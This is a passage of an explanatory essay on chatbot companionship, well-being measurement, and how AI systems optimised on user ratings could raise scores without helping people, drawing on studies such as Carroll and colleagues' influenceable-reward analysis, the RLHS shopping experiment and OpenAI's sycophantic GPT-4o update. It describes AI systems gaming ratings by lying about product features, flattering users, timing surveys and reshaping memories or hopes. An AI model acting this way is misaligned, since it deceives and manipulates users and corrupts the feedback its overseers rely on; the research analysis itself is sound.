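| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

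Kirk and colleagues worry about the 23% who came to like the chatbot less while wanting it more, because addiction can follow the same pattern. The figure includes people who had cold chatbots. It also reflects only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell very slightly counts the same as someone who became thoroughly bored.

Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If the two changes had been unrelated, about 28% of participants (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both. The actual figure was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together.

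The comparison between versions is more informative because people were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people who had a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up liking the chatbot less and wanting it more. When the friendly version discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed policy, the difference was one more person in every 11. That is a real risk for a product with millions of users, though the trial doesn't show that these people were addicted or that wanting the chatbot more harmed them.

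### No visible gain in well-being

Before and after the month, participants answered questionnaires about depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness, and contact with friends and family. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between the friendly and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (margin of error −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). A large benefit from a month of friendliness is therefore unlikely.

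The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy, even though they had found their first conversations more engaging.

The month-long trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because everyone in it talked to one. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared its participants with people who had only one session. At the end of the month, the policy debaters had better emotional health than the single-session group, and people who discussed personal matters had about the same. This suggests that the personal conversations did no direct harm but may have taken the place of something more useful. The month-long and single-session participants were recruited from the same pool, but the researchers didn't assign them to those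 groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The questionnaires also can't substitute for a measure of life evaluation. Someone could become less anxious without moving up the ladder, or move up it because she was proud of having started a difficult conversation with her father. A question about life as a whole would have taken a few seconds to answer, but the study didn't include one, so the life evaluation score is missing.

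### When the payments stop

Kirk and colleagues paid people to come back each day, so attendance is weak evidence of how much they wanted to. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) checked what people did after the payments ended. They randomly assigned 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished.

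The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users expressed a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. Four weeks after the study, only 14 of the 65 chatbot users who replied (22%) said they had continued the activity at all, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%).

The result counts against the idea that a few weeks with a companion chatbot will hook most people. It is consistent with the finding that a friendly chatbot increases people's wish for AI companionship more than a cold one does, since both kinds might still be less tempting than Wordle.

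Chatbot users who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score clearly higher or lower on an 18-item questionnaire about their social lives. A company that asked customers whether its chatbot had helped them could therefore get good reviews even if their social lives had not measurably improved.

### Do users need more to feel the same?

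Faded enjoyment leads to escalation only if people respond by seeking more. Addiction researchers use "tolerance" to mean needing more and more of an activity to get the same effect. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, adapted questions about tolerance from a Facebook addiction scale. They recruited 110 people who already used Replika or the similar service Character.AI and had them talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks.

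Average tolerance did not rise. On a scale from 1 to 7, it was 3.72 after the first conversation, then 3.40, 3.46 and 3.47. Only 84 people remained by the last week, and people who had lost interest were more likely to leave, which should have pushed the average up. Still, four conversations may be too few for tolerance to develop, and the study had no comparison group.

The questions also don't separate tolerance from enthusiasm. Hwang and colleagues give the example "I find myself feeling an urge to use my AI companion more and more". Someone might agree because her conversations have become dull and she needs longer ones, or because they are as good as ever and she has discovered how much she likes them. Only the first would be evidence for escalation. Asking users how enjoyable the last ten minutes had been, and comparing their answers over several months, would help to distinguish the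 two.

### A year of use and less time with people

Pleasant time with a chatbot can also replace time with friends. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more intensively a year later, and more for companionship. Those who were still heavily engaged reported lower well-being, mainly because they also spent less time with other people in person.

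The links were weak. Chatbot interaction that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, which in turn was associated with well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Zhang and colleagues asked about current chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't show which came first. Someone whose friends had moved away, for example, might turn to a chatbot because they had less company.

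The study's well-being scale included life evaluation through the statement "I am satisfied with my life", but averaged it with five other items, three of which concerned loneliness, belonging and support from others. The average score will therefore tend to fall when people see less of each other, even if they are just as satisfied with their lives.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported feeling lonelier on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected later.

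An experiment gives better evidence that AI can displace human contact, though its participants mostly used AI for work and practical tasks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to lose access to AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations. Some had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to ChatGPT. But even here, the reduction in loneliness did not come with a clear improvement in emotional state.

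### The missing experiment

None of these studies made the chatbot steadily more stimulating. No longitudinal chatbot trial appears to have done so while measuring momentary pleasure, remembered pleasure and life evaluation, so nobody knows whether escalation would keep the pleasure going, lead people to remember the experience as more pleasant, or change how they judge their lives.

Yet many users may already be talking to chatbots that are slowly getting friendlier. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, and friendliness rose by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as friendly as the researchers' own chatbot at a strength of 0.28, not far below the level people liked best.

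Their method would make the missing experiment fairly easy to run. One group could use the chatbot at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in successive weeks, a second could use the same strengths in reverse, and a third could stay at 0.5 all month. In the last week, the rising and steady groups would talk to the same chatbot, so any difference in enjoyment would have to come from what they were used to. The adaptation model predicts that the rising group would enjoy that week more.

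Participants would rate their feelings during the conversations and at random times on the same evenings. They would rate the month as a whole when it ended, and place their lives on the ladder before the month, after it and several weeks later. The evening ratings should continue through those weeks, in case the earlier pleasure leaves the rising group feeling worse afterwards.

A fourth group could use a chatbot whose friendliness rises gradually from 0.25 to 1, while a fifth uses one set at 1 from the start. If the fourth group enjoyed the last week no more than the fifth did, the gradual increase would not have made an overfriendly chatbot easier to like.

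## How an AI system could raise each score without improving a life

In the chatbot trials, researchers set how friendly each chatbot would be and then measured how people responded. A system trained to raise a score would instead learn its own behavior, and it might get the highest score by changing the person who gives it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when a system would score higher by doing this.

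They use θ for a person's "cognitive state", which covers everything about her that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. If we leave out changes in the outside world, R(a; θ) is the value she gives to action a when she is in state θ. The system acts H times, and its actions can change θ. The designer has to decide whose judgments to add up, and three of the options are:

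- **Real-time reward**, Σ R(aₜ; θₜ), counts each action as the person judges it when it happens.
- **Final reward**, Σ R(aₜ; θ_H), counts every action as she judges it at the end.
- **Initial reward**, Σ R(aₜ; θ₀), counts every action as she would have judged it at the start.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He values the two actions as follows.

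| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts four times.

| | Real-time reward | Final reward | Initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows them | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Always shows them | −100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 200 | 400 | −400 |

A system that maximizes real-time reward accepts Bob's anger at the first step because he will approve of every later step once he is a believer. This is always worthwhile over three or more steps, but not over two, where the total would be 0 instead of 20. A system that maximizes final reward would convert him even if it acted only once, because Bob would already be a believer when he judged that action.

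Initial reward protects Bob only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a believer, the system would have kept him one, and converted him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a believer assumes that 100 points from the believer are worth as much as 100 points from the man he used to be. Natural Bob could object that his −100 was too mild and make it more negative until it outweighed everything the believer would gain. The believer could then raise his own numbers, and the model provides no way to settle the disagreement.

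The same numbers can also describe a case where the influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. It nudges her anyway, and after exercising she is glad it did and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so a formula that uses only the numbers can't rate the trainer as good and the conspiracy theories as bad.

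Real-time reward resembles total momentary pleasure, and final reward resembles remembered pleasure, but this is only an analogy. R measures how a person judges what the system does, and Bob could enjoy a video he disapproves of. Final reward also adds up every step, whereas people looking back on an episode mostly neglect its length. Life evaluation also partly resembles final reward, because the person answers as whoever they have become by the time of the survey.

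### Eight ways to choose whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system may turn her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | She can't change her mind, and may end up miserable |
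| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have developed without the system | The system can't help her develop better judgment than she would have had anyway, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't change how her judgments develop | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | The system ignores later costs |
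| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could exist, each of whom must find the result at least as good as if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Optimizing for a person's initial reward can make them miserable, as in an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial judgments encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet but hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows the judgments he started with.

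ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows only influence that every version of the person would welcome. Natural Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, so the system must leave him alone. For the same reason, it must leave Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective is right for every case, though they are somewhat reassured that people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

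Companies already use similar objectives. Recommender systems that plan ahead usually add up clicks or other engagement as it happens, which is close to real-time reward. Standard chatbot training on human feedback uses something closer to final reward, because people compare replies after reading them. A chatbot can therefore increase its reward by flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

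### More pleasure in the sessions, less outside them

Because the entertainment company's slider runs only during sessions, a system that maximized the slider's readings could make the rest of the evening duller without lowering its score. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example in which clickbait gets a better reaction than ordinary news at first but makes readers trust the recommendations less. A system that maximizes real-time reward over a fixed period shows ordinary news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because the loss of trust comes after the scoring stops.

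Scoring a longer period would make this trick less effective, and YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer period also gives a system more time to collect higher scores from people it has changed, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her.

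A system could also raise total pleasure by making people dependent on it. Suppose the woman used to watch for half an hour at 6 and then spend two and a half hours with friends at 7. With neutral at 5, her evening totaled 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 point-hours. Now cliffhangers and reminders keep her on the app for all three hours at 5.5, which totals 1.5 point-hours. The total the company measures on the app has tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5, but she has lost nearly three quarters of her evening's pleasure. If the company counts clicks instead of slider readings, it won't notice that she enjoys each minute less, because people can click on things they want but no longer like.

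The easiest way to raise a momentary pleasure score is to influence the measurement without making people feel better. A system that chose when to show the rating slider could learn to show it just after a joke. If a friendly character asked for the rating and looked hurt by anything below an 8, many people would rate higher to spare its feelings, much as car buyers do for a salesman.

A defender of momentary pleasure can reply that most of this is a failure of measurement, since a complete total would include the duller evenings. If someone independent of the company asked the woman how she felt at random times all day, the system would lose most of the score it gained by displacing her friends or leaving her bored afterwards. This is a good reply to the tricks that rely on unmeasured hours, but it doesn't help with Bob, whose readings might be complete and sincere.

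### Memories better than the evenings

A system can raise remembered pleasure more cheaply because it can concentrate on a few minutes of each session, as with the late burst in the worked model. It could fill the rest with whatever was cheapest to license and spend the savings on the ending.

The system could also raise the score by choosing when to ask. After a good ending it would send the survey immediately, and after a disappointing one it would wait for a better evening and ask about the whole fortnight. The system would not have to lie, and the woman could answer every question honestly.

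What she hears and sees afterwards can also change her memory. Braun (1999) argued in *Postexperience Advertising Effects on Consumer Memory* that people confuse the language and images of advertisements with their own memories of using a product, and may come to believe their experience was as the advertisement suggested. An AI system could do the same with material about one customer, such as a highlights video of her month or a chat about her favorite evenings.

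Experiments have shown that AI can give people false memories of what they saw. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 Americans two minutes to look through 24 photographs. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Afterward, depending on their group, they saw the same photographs again, AI-edited versions, five-second AI videos made from the originals, or videos made from the edited versions. The edits changed half of the photographs, for example by altering a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle.

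The researchers then asked about the original photographs. On the 12 questions about details that the edits had targeted, people who had seen the originals twice gave an average of 2.3 wrong answers, compared with 3.8 for those who saw edited photographs and 4.6 for those who saw videos of them. People in the last group were also more confident in their false memories, even though the pictures were labeled as enhanced. But they had seen each original for only about five seconds, and the photographs weren't of their own lives, so their memories were probably weak to begin with.

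Conversation can have a similar effect. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of a robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was about a camera where the robbers had "dropped off the car", though they had arrived on foot. The questions came from a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a language-model chatbot. Chan and colleagues had told the language model to agree with people's answers, so when people confirmed a false detail, it praised them and elaborated on the detail.

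| Group | False memories right afterwards | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People questioned by the language-model chatbot accepted a larger share of the five false details than people who were not questioned. The gap shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 in a week, because people who had not been questioned made more mistakes as time passed. The written survey also misled people, so the chatbot's praise and elaboration account for only part of its effect.

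Both experiments tested memory of facts rather than enjoyment. Someone who wrongly remembers a getaway car may still remember accurately how frightened she was. But memories of enjoyment might be easier to change, since most people have no record to check them against. The entertainment company could test this by sending half its subscribers a flattering highlights video before asking all of them to rate the month, then comparing each group's ratings with its slider readings.

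People may also forget how much of an account came from a machine. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were worse at remembering who had produced the ideas and sentences when they had used the chatbot, especially if it had supplied only the idea or only the sentence. Someone who wrote a diary with an AI assistant might later mistake its cheerful phrases for their own.

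### When changing a memory helps

Some people want to change their records of the past. Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *I'm happy even though it's not real*, asked 12 people to edit their own photographs with AI. The participants often cared more about matching how a day had felt than about accuracy. One woman remembered unbearable heat on a day that looked overcast in her photograph, so she added sunshine. All 12 said that editing made them notice new details or associations, and some recalled things they had forgotten.

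However, eight of them worried that convincing edits might change their memories. One had swapped hats with a friend on a trip and used AI to replace the friend's hat with her own in a photo, because it made her look more energetic. She realized that if she kept the edited picture, she might one day forget the swap. The study had only 12 participants and didn't test their memory later, so it can't show how often such edits would change memories.

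Changing a painful memory can also make the next experience easier. *Parent–Child Reminiscing about Past Pain as a Preparatory Technique* describes a trial in children who needed repeated lumbar punctures for cancer treatment. A short session helped them correct exaggerated memories and notice how well they had coped, and they were less distressed before later procedures. The method doesn't always work. After surgery, children had less distressing memories of pain when their parents helped reframe them. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Parent-Led Memory-Reframing Intervention* tested this approach with 74 children getting COVID-19 vaccines and found no significant difference in the pain they remembered or felt next time.

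So it would be a mistake to forbid a system from ever influencing memories. The children's new memories were meant to be more accurate, and the woman who added sunshine knew she was changing hers. Neither justification would apply to a company that secretly made its customers' memories more pleasant before surveying them.

### Contentment with less

Someone can become more satisfied with her life by wanting less from it. The philosopher Jon Elster called one version of this adaptive preference formation. His example was the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we go by the fox's satisfaction, he loses nothing when someone fences off the vine.

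The economist Amartya Sen thought that people's ability to adapt to hardship ruled out happiness and satisfied desires as measures of well-being. In a passage quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he wrote that someone hungry, homeless and ill may still be happy if she has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed looking instead at what people do and are able to do (Teschl and Comim 2005, *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities*). *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* compares preferences that change with circumstances to a measuring rod that changes length along with the table it measures.

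An AI system could produce such preferences deliberately. Suppose the woman hopes to retrain as a nurse and rates her life a 7 because she feels stuck in her job. Every time she mentions nursing, an assistant that maximizes her life evaluation tells her about the debt and the night shifts. After a few months she stops thinking about nursing and rates her life an 8. The assistant may have told her only true things, but it never mentioned the nurses who were glad they had switched.

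Yet giving up a hope is sometimes wise. A runner with a damaged knee who stops dreaming of marathons and takes up swimming hasn't deceived herself. The philosopher Serene Khader argues that some cases usually called adaptive preferences don't fit Elster's definition. Sumner's test of whether satisfaction is informed and autonomous helps distinguish the runner from the woman. The runner knows the facts about her knee, while the woman doesn't know that her assistant chose which facts to mention in order to raise her score. If she found out and still didn't want to be a nurse, her 8 would be more believable.

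Persuasion can also change how people see their past. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) argues that a chatbot can introduce and sustain false beliefs, memories and stories about oneself, partly because it converses with users and affirms what they say. A man who blamed his divorce entirely on his wife might rate his life higher after a year of conversations with a chatbot that agreed. A good friend would sometimes disagree with him, which might leave his rating lower.

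### The same life on a different scale

A score can also rise when neither the life nor the person's opinion of it has changed. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* uses the term "scale norming", as distinct from adaptation, for people using different scales to answer the same question in different years. If an assistant convinced the woman that her best possible life, the top step of the Cantril ladder, was only a little better than her present one, she would have to place herself higher on the ladder, even if she felt no more satisfied.

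Statisticians usually assume that the steps of a satisfaction scale are equal, that different people use the scale in the same way, and that each person's use of it stays the same over time. *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) challenges these assumptions, using long interviews about how people arrive at their answers. The economist Claudia Senik quotes Richard Easterlin's older observation that people typically think they were worse off in the past, although the happiness they report stays constant. One explanation is that their lives have improved, but they now need a better life to give the same score.

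Some evidence suggests that people's use of satisfaction scales doesn't change much over time. *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, an online discussion, describes a 2020 study by Prati and Senik in which Germans chose which of nine pictures best showed how their satisfaction had changed over the years. The pictures included lines that stayed flat, rose, or rose and then fell. People's choices closely matched the answers they had given at the time. If their use of the scale had changed a lot, many people whose answers had stayed flat should have chosen a rising line. This is reassuring about ordinary surveys, but nobody had been trying to change how these people used the scale.

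To check for such changes, a researcher could ask the woman to rate short descriptions of other people's lives before and after she used the assistant. If she gave a fictional shop worker's life a 5 before and a 6 after, her standards or her use of the numbers probably changed. The test wouldn't show which of them changed, or whether the change was bad.

### Which score is easiest to game?

The table compares the main methods, because two ways of gaming the same score can differ more than the scores do.

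| Score and method | What the system must control | When the score rises | How to detect it | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary: stronger or longer sessions | The program and the reminders | Within minutes | Readings outside the sessions | Duller evenings, less time with friends |
| Momentary: better-timed prompts | When the slider appears | At once | Prompts at random times | Slight, unless it hides a bad program |
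| Remembered: staged ending | The last few minutes | When the episode ends | Readings taken during the episode | Long dull stretches |
| Remembered: altered memory | Pictures or conversations afterwards | Minutes to weeks later | Earlier readings and original records | Bad choices based on false memories |
| Life evaluation: lower hopes | Advice over a long period | After months | Hard to tell from wisdom | Missed chances to improve her life |
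| Life evaluation: different use of the scale | How she understands the numbers | At the next survey | Ratings of fictional lives | Slight for her, but misleading for policy |

Momentary pleasure is the easiest score to experiment on because a system can try something and see the result seconds later. But a second set of readings can expose many of the ways a system might inflate this score. Lowering someone's hopes takes much longer, but it is the most worrying method here because it removes the dissatisfaction that might have led them to notice that something was wrong and change it.

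Life evaluation provides feedback slowly, which gives some protection against a system learning to raise the score without improving a life. If the woman's assistant sent her 20 messages a day for four weeks, it would have sent 560 messages and received one new answer about her life, so it could not tell which messages had affected that answer. It would be just as hard for the assistant to learn which messages had helped her.

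Noise in the answers does less to prevent gaming. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions of its program at the 5% significance level. It needs about 63 people per version to detect a one-point gain on the slider. On the earlier calculation, the same gain during the sessions would raise life evaluation by only about 0.03 points, which would take about 70,000 people per version to detect.

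Suppose that reminding people of three good things in their lives, just before the survey, raises their answers by 0.3 points. The company could detect that with about 700 people per version. A system that tried both would need only a hundredth as much data to find the reminder as to find the better program. An outside survey firm could prevent this by asking at a time the system couldn't predict, but that wouldn't stop an assistant from talking her out of nursing over the previous six months.

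## What happened when chatbots were trained on immediate ratings

When researchers trained chatbots to earn high ratings at the end of a conversation, the chatbots began falsely telling customers that products had certain features. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this training with an alternative in which the rater learns how the advice turned out before rating it.

### A shop assistant that aims to please

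In the experiment's imaginary online shop, a customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and needs one with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see which products have it, so the customer has to ask. She then buys one of the three or none.

Liang and colleagues scored the result with a measure they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product without the feature she needs
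- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid

If the two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77.

The training ratings came from a large language model playing the customer. It talked to chatbots at two shops, decided what to buy, and picked the shop with the better service. In one version of the training, it judged the shops by the conversations alone, while in the other it first learned whether its purchase had the required feature. Each chatbot started as one of two small open models, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, and was trained on 10,000 of these comparisons.

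Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered true utility. In one case, simulated customers' average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average true utility fell to −0.71. An average that low means at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. When the simulated customers learned the outcome before rating, the average rating fell to 0.41 and true utility rose to 0.18. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

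### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 Americans. Each person went through one shopping scenario with a randomly assigned chatbot. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

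| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings given after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people per chatbot, a difference of 0.05 in the first rating could easily be due to chance. A shop that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot, even though one of them left customers worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

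Nobody spent their own money, and the study took most people about five minutes. The chatbots were also much smaller than the ones most people use now, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real product. The simulated ratings are less of a worry here, because in a separate check with ten scenarios, 30 people judged each pair of shops and the language model picked the same shop as the majority every time. But it is easy to tell whether a television has the right resolution, and a language model might be much worse at predicting whether a month of comedy would make someone's other evenings dull.

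### Why learning the outcome helps

A customer who has just finished a conversation doesn't know how her purchase will turn out, so her rating depends partly on what she expects. Liang and colleagues call the benefit she expects the foresight value, and compare it with a hindsight value that uses a separate prediction of what will happen:

- foresight value = average utility, weighted by how likely **she** thinks each outcome is
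- hindsight value = average utility, weighted by how likely **the simulator** thinks each outcome is

The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic. But the simulator uses the product's details, not what the chatbot said about them, so a false claim can't improve the simulated television.

Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. If it claims that the cheapest one qualifies, she buys it expecting a utility of 1 and gets −1. Rating the chatbot by her expectations therefore favors the lie, while rating it by the outcome favors honesty. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told this kind of lie about two televisions, while the one trained on outcomes said that none of the three qualified.

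The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced it with a much smaller model, true utility in one comparison fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. A poor simulator adds errors to the ratings, but the chatbot can't cause those errors by exaggerating.

It does matter how far ahead the rater can see. If she sees N steps of consequences after the conversation, Liang and colleagues show that the error in comparing two chatbots is at most

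γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results of a single step. If γ is 0.9 and results range from 0 to 1, the maximum error is 9 when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10, and about 0.05 when N is 50. A wrong television disappoints its buyer at once, so a short wait is enough. An assistant that slowly crowds out someone's friends might need a much longer one.

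The rater also has to see the consequences that matter for judging the advice. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained on outcomes mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and got her adjustable racks. She had no reason to complain, because this version of the training gave her no information about the products she hadn't bought. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the rater the details of all three products, which would have exposed the omission.

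Even complete information wouldn't stop a chatbot from persuading the customer that 8K is a waste of money. The theory treats her preferences as fixed, so it leaves out the problem in Bob's case.

### Hindsight is different from memory

In this experiment, hindsight means knowing the consequences of the advice. The shoppers gave their second rating only minutes after the first, so they had little time to forget the conversation. Their second rating was lower because they had learned that the product was wrong. A shopper could say without contradiction that she had enjoyed talking to the chatbot and that its advice was terrible.

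The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 therefore shows that people can't rate advice well before they know where it leads. It isn't evidence about whether momentary or remembered pleasure is the better guide to how good an experience was.

Outside an experiment, a delayed rating usually reflects both the consequences of a conversation and the rater's memory of it. A customer who rates the chatbot a month later knows whether the television suits her, but she may remember only the joke at the end of the conversation. Her rating would correct for the chatbot's false claims, but the peak-end rule or anything the shop had sent her in the meantime could still influence it.

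A shop could separate the two effects by randomly assigning customers to rate the chatbot either the same day or a month later, and telling half of each group whether their product met their requirements. The product would have to be something customers couldn't check for themselves, such as a warranty. Among customers who weren't told, a difference between the early and late ratings would point to memory or to something else that changed during the month. The shop could also ask separately how pleasant the conversation was and how good the advice was.

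The distinction is harder to apply to the entertainment course because some of the consequences are feelings. If the course makes the woman's ordinary evenings dull, she would need to know that to rate the course in hindsight.

### The update that flattered its users

Immediate ratings seem to have caused a similar problem in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

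OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on replies to the signals used to reward the model during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Because several things changed at once, the case is weaker evidence about ratings than the shopping experiment, where the researchers varied only what the rater knew.

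Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between replies, and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. But the trial relied largely on the same kind of immediate reaction that the company had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment was likely to pass. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release.

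OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A longer trial might have helped, since the friendly chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' study lost more than half of their extra appeal in a month. However, some users could have kept liking the flattery, and their long-term satisfaction would then have counted in favor of the flattering model.

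### How people rated advice they came to regret

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, has looked for harmful influence in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a conversation disempowering if it gives the user false beliefs, leads her to value judgments that aren't really her own, or gets her to act against her values. This definition overlaps with Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed and autonomous. They could seldom see what people did afterwards, so they mostly measured a conversation's potential to have these effects.

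Anthropic used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It estimates that about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to give the user false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. People usually gave up control without Claude pushing them to. They asked it what to do or to write a message for them, and it complied.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, to find out how people felt about such exchanges. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of harm. But the share was below average where there were signs that users had actually adopted value judgments that weren't their own or acted against their values. Some people had sent romantic partners or relatives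 messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Nobody in this study rated the same conversation twice, so the ratings can't show whether users changed their minds as the shoppers did. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and often identified the harmful ones partly by the user's expressions of regret. Someone who has just told a chatbot that it made her do something stupid is unlikely to click thumbs-up, so the low ratings partly result from how the researchers selected the conversations. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users.

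People who seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude still gave an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because they believed in elaborate conspiracies, and most of these people expressed no regret.

Waiting for the consequences would not fix these ratings. The shoppers changed their minds because someone they had reason to trust told them the product was wrong. But a man who believes his colleagues are spying on him may see their anger at his accusations as further proof, and not realize that the advice he took was bad.

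Companies often train chatbots on scores from a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people would prefer, rather than on raw clicks. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from made little difference to how often it chose a disempowering one. So it didn't show the strong preference for disempowering replies that the clicks suggested, but it also did little to protect users from them.

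### What the companies say they want

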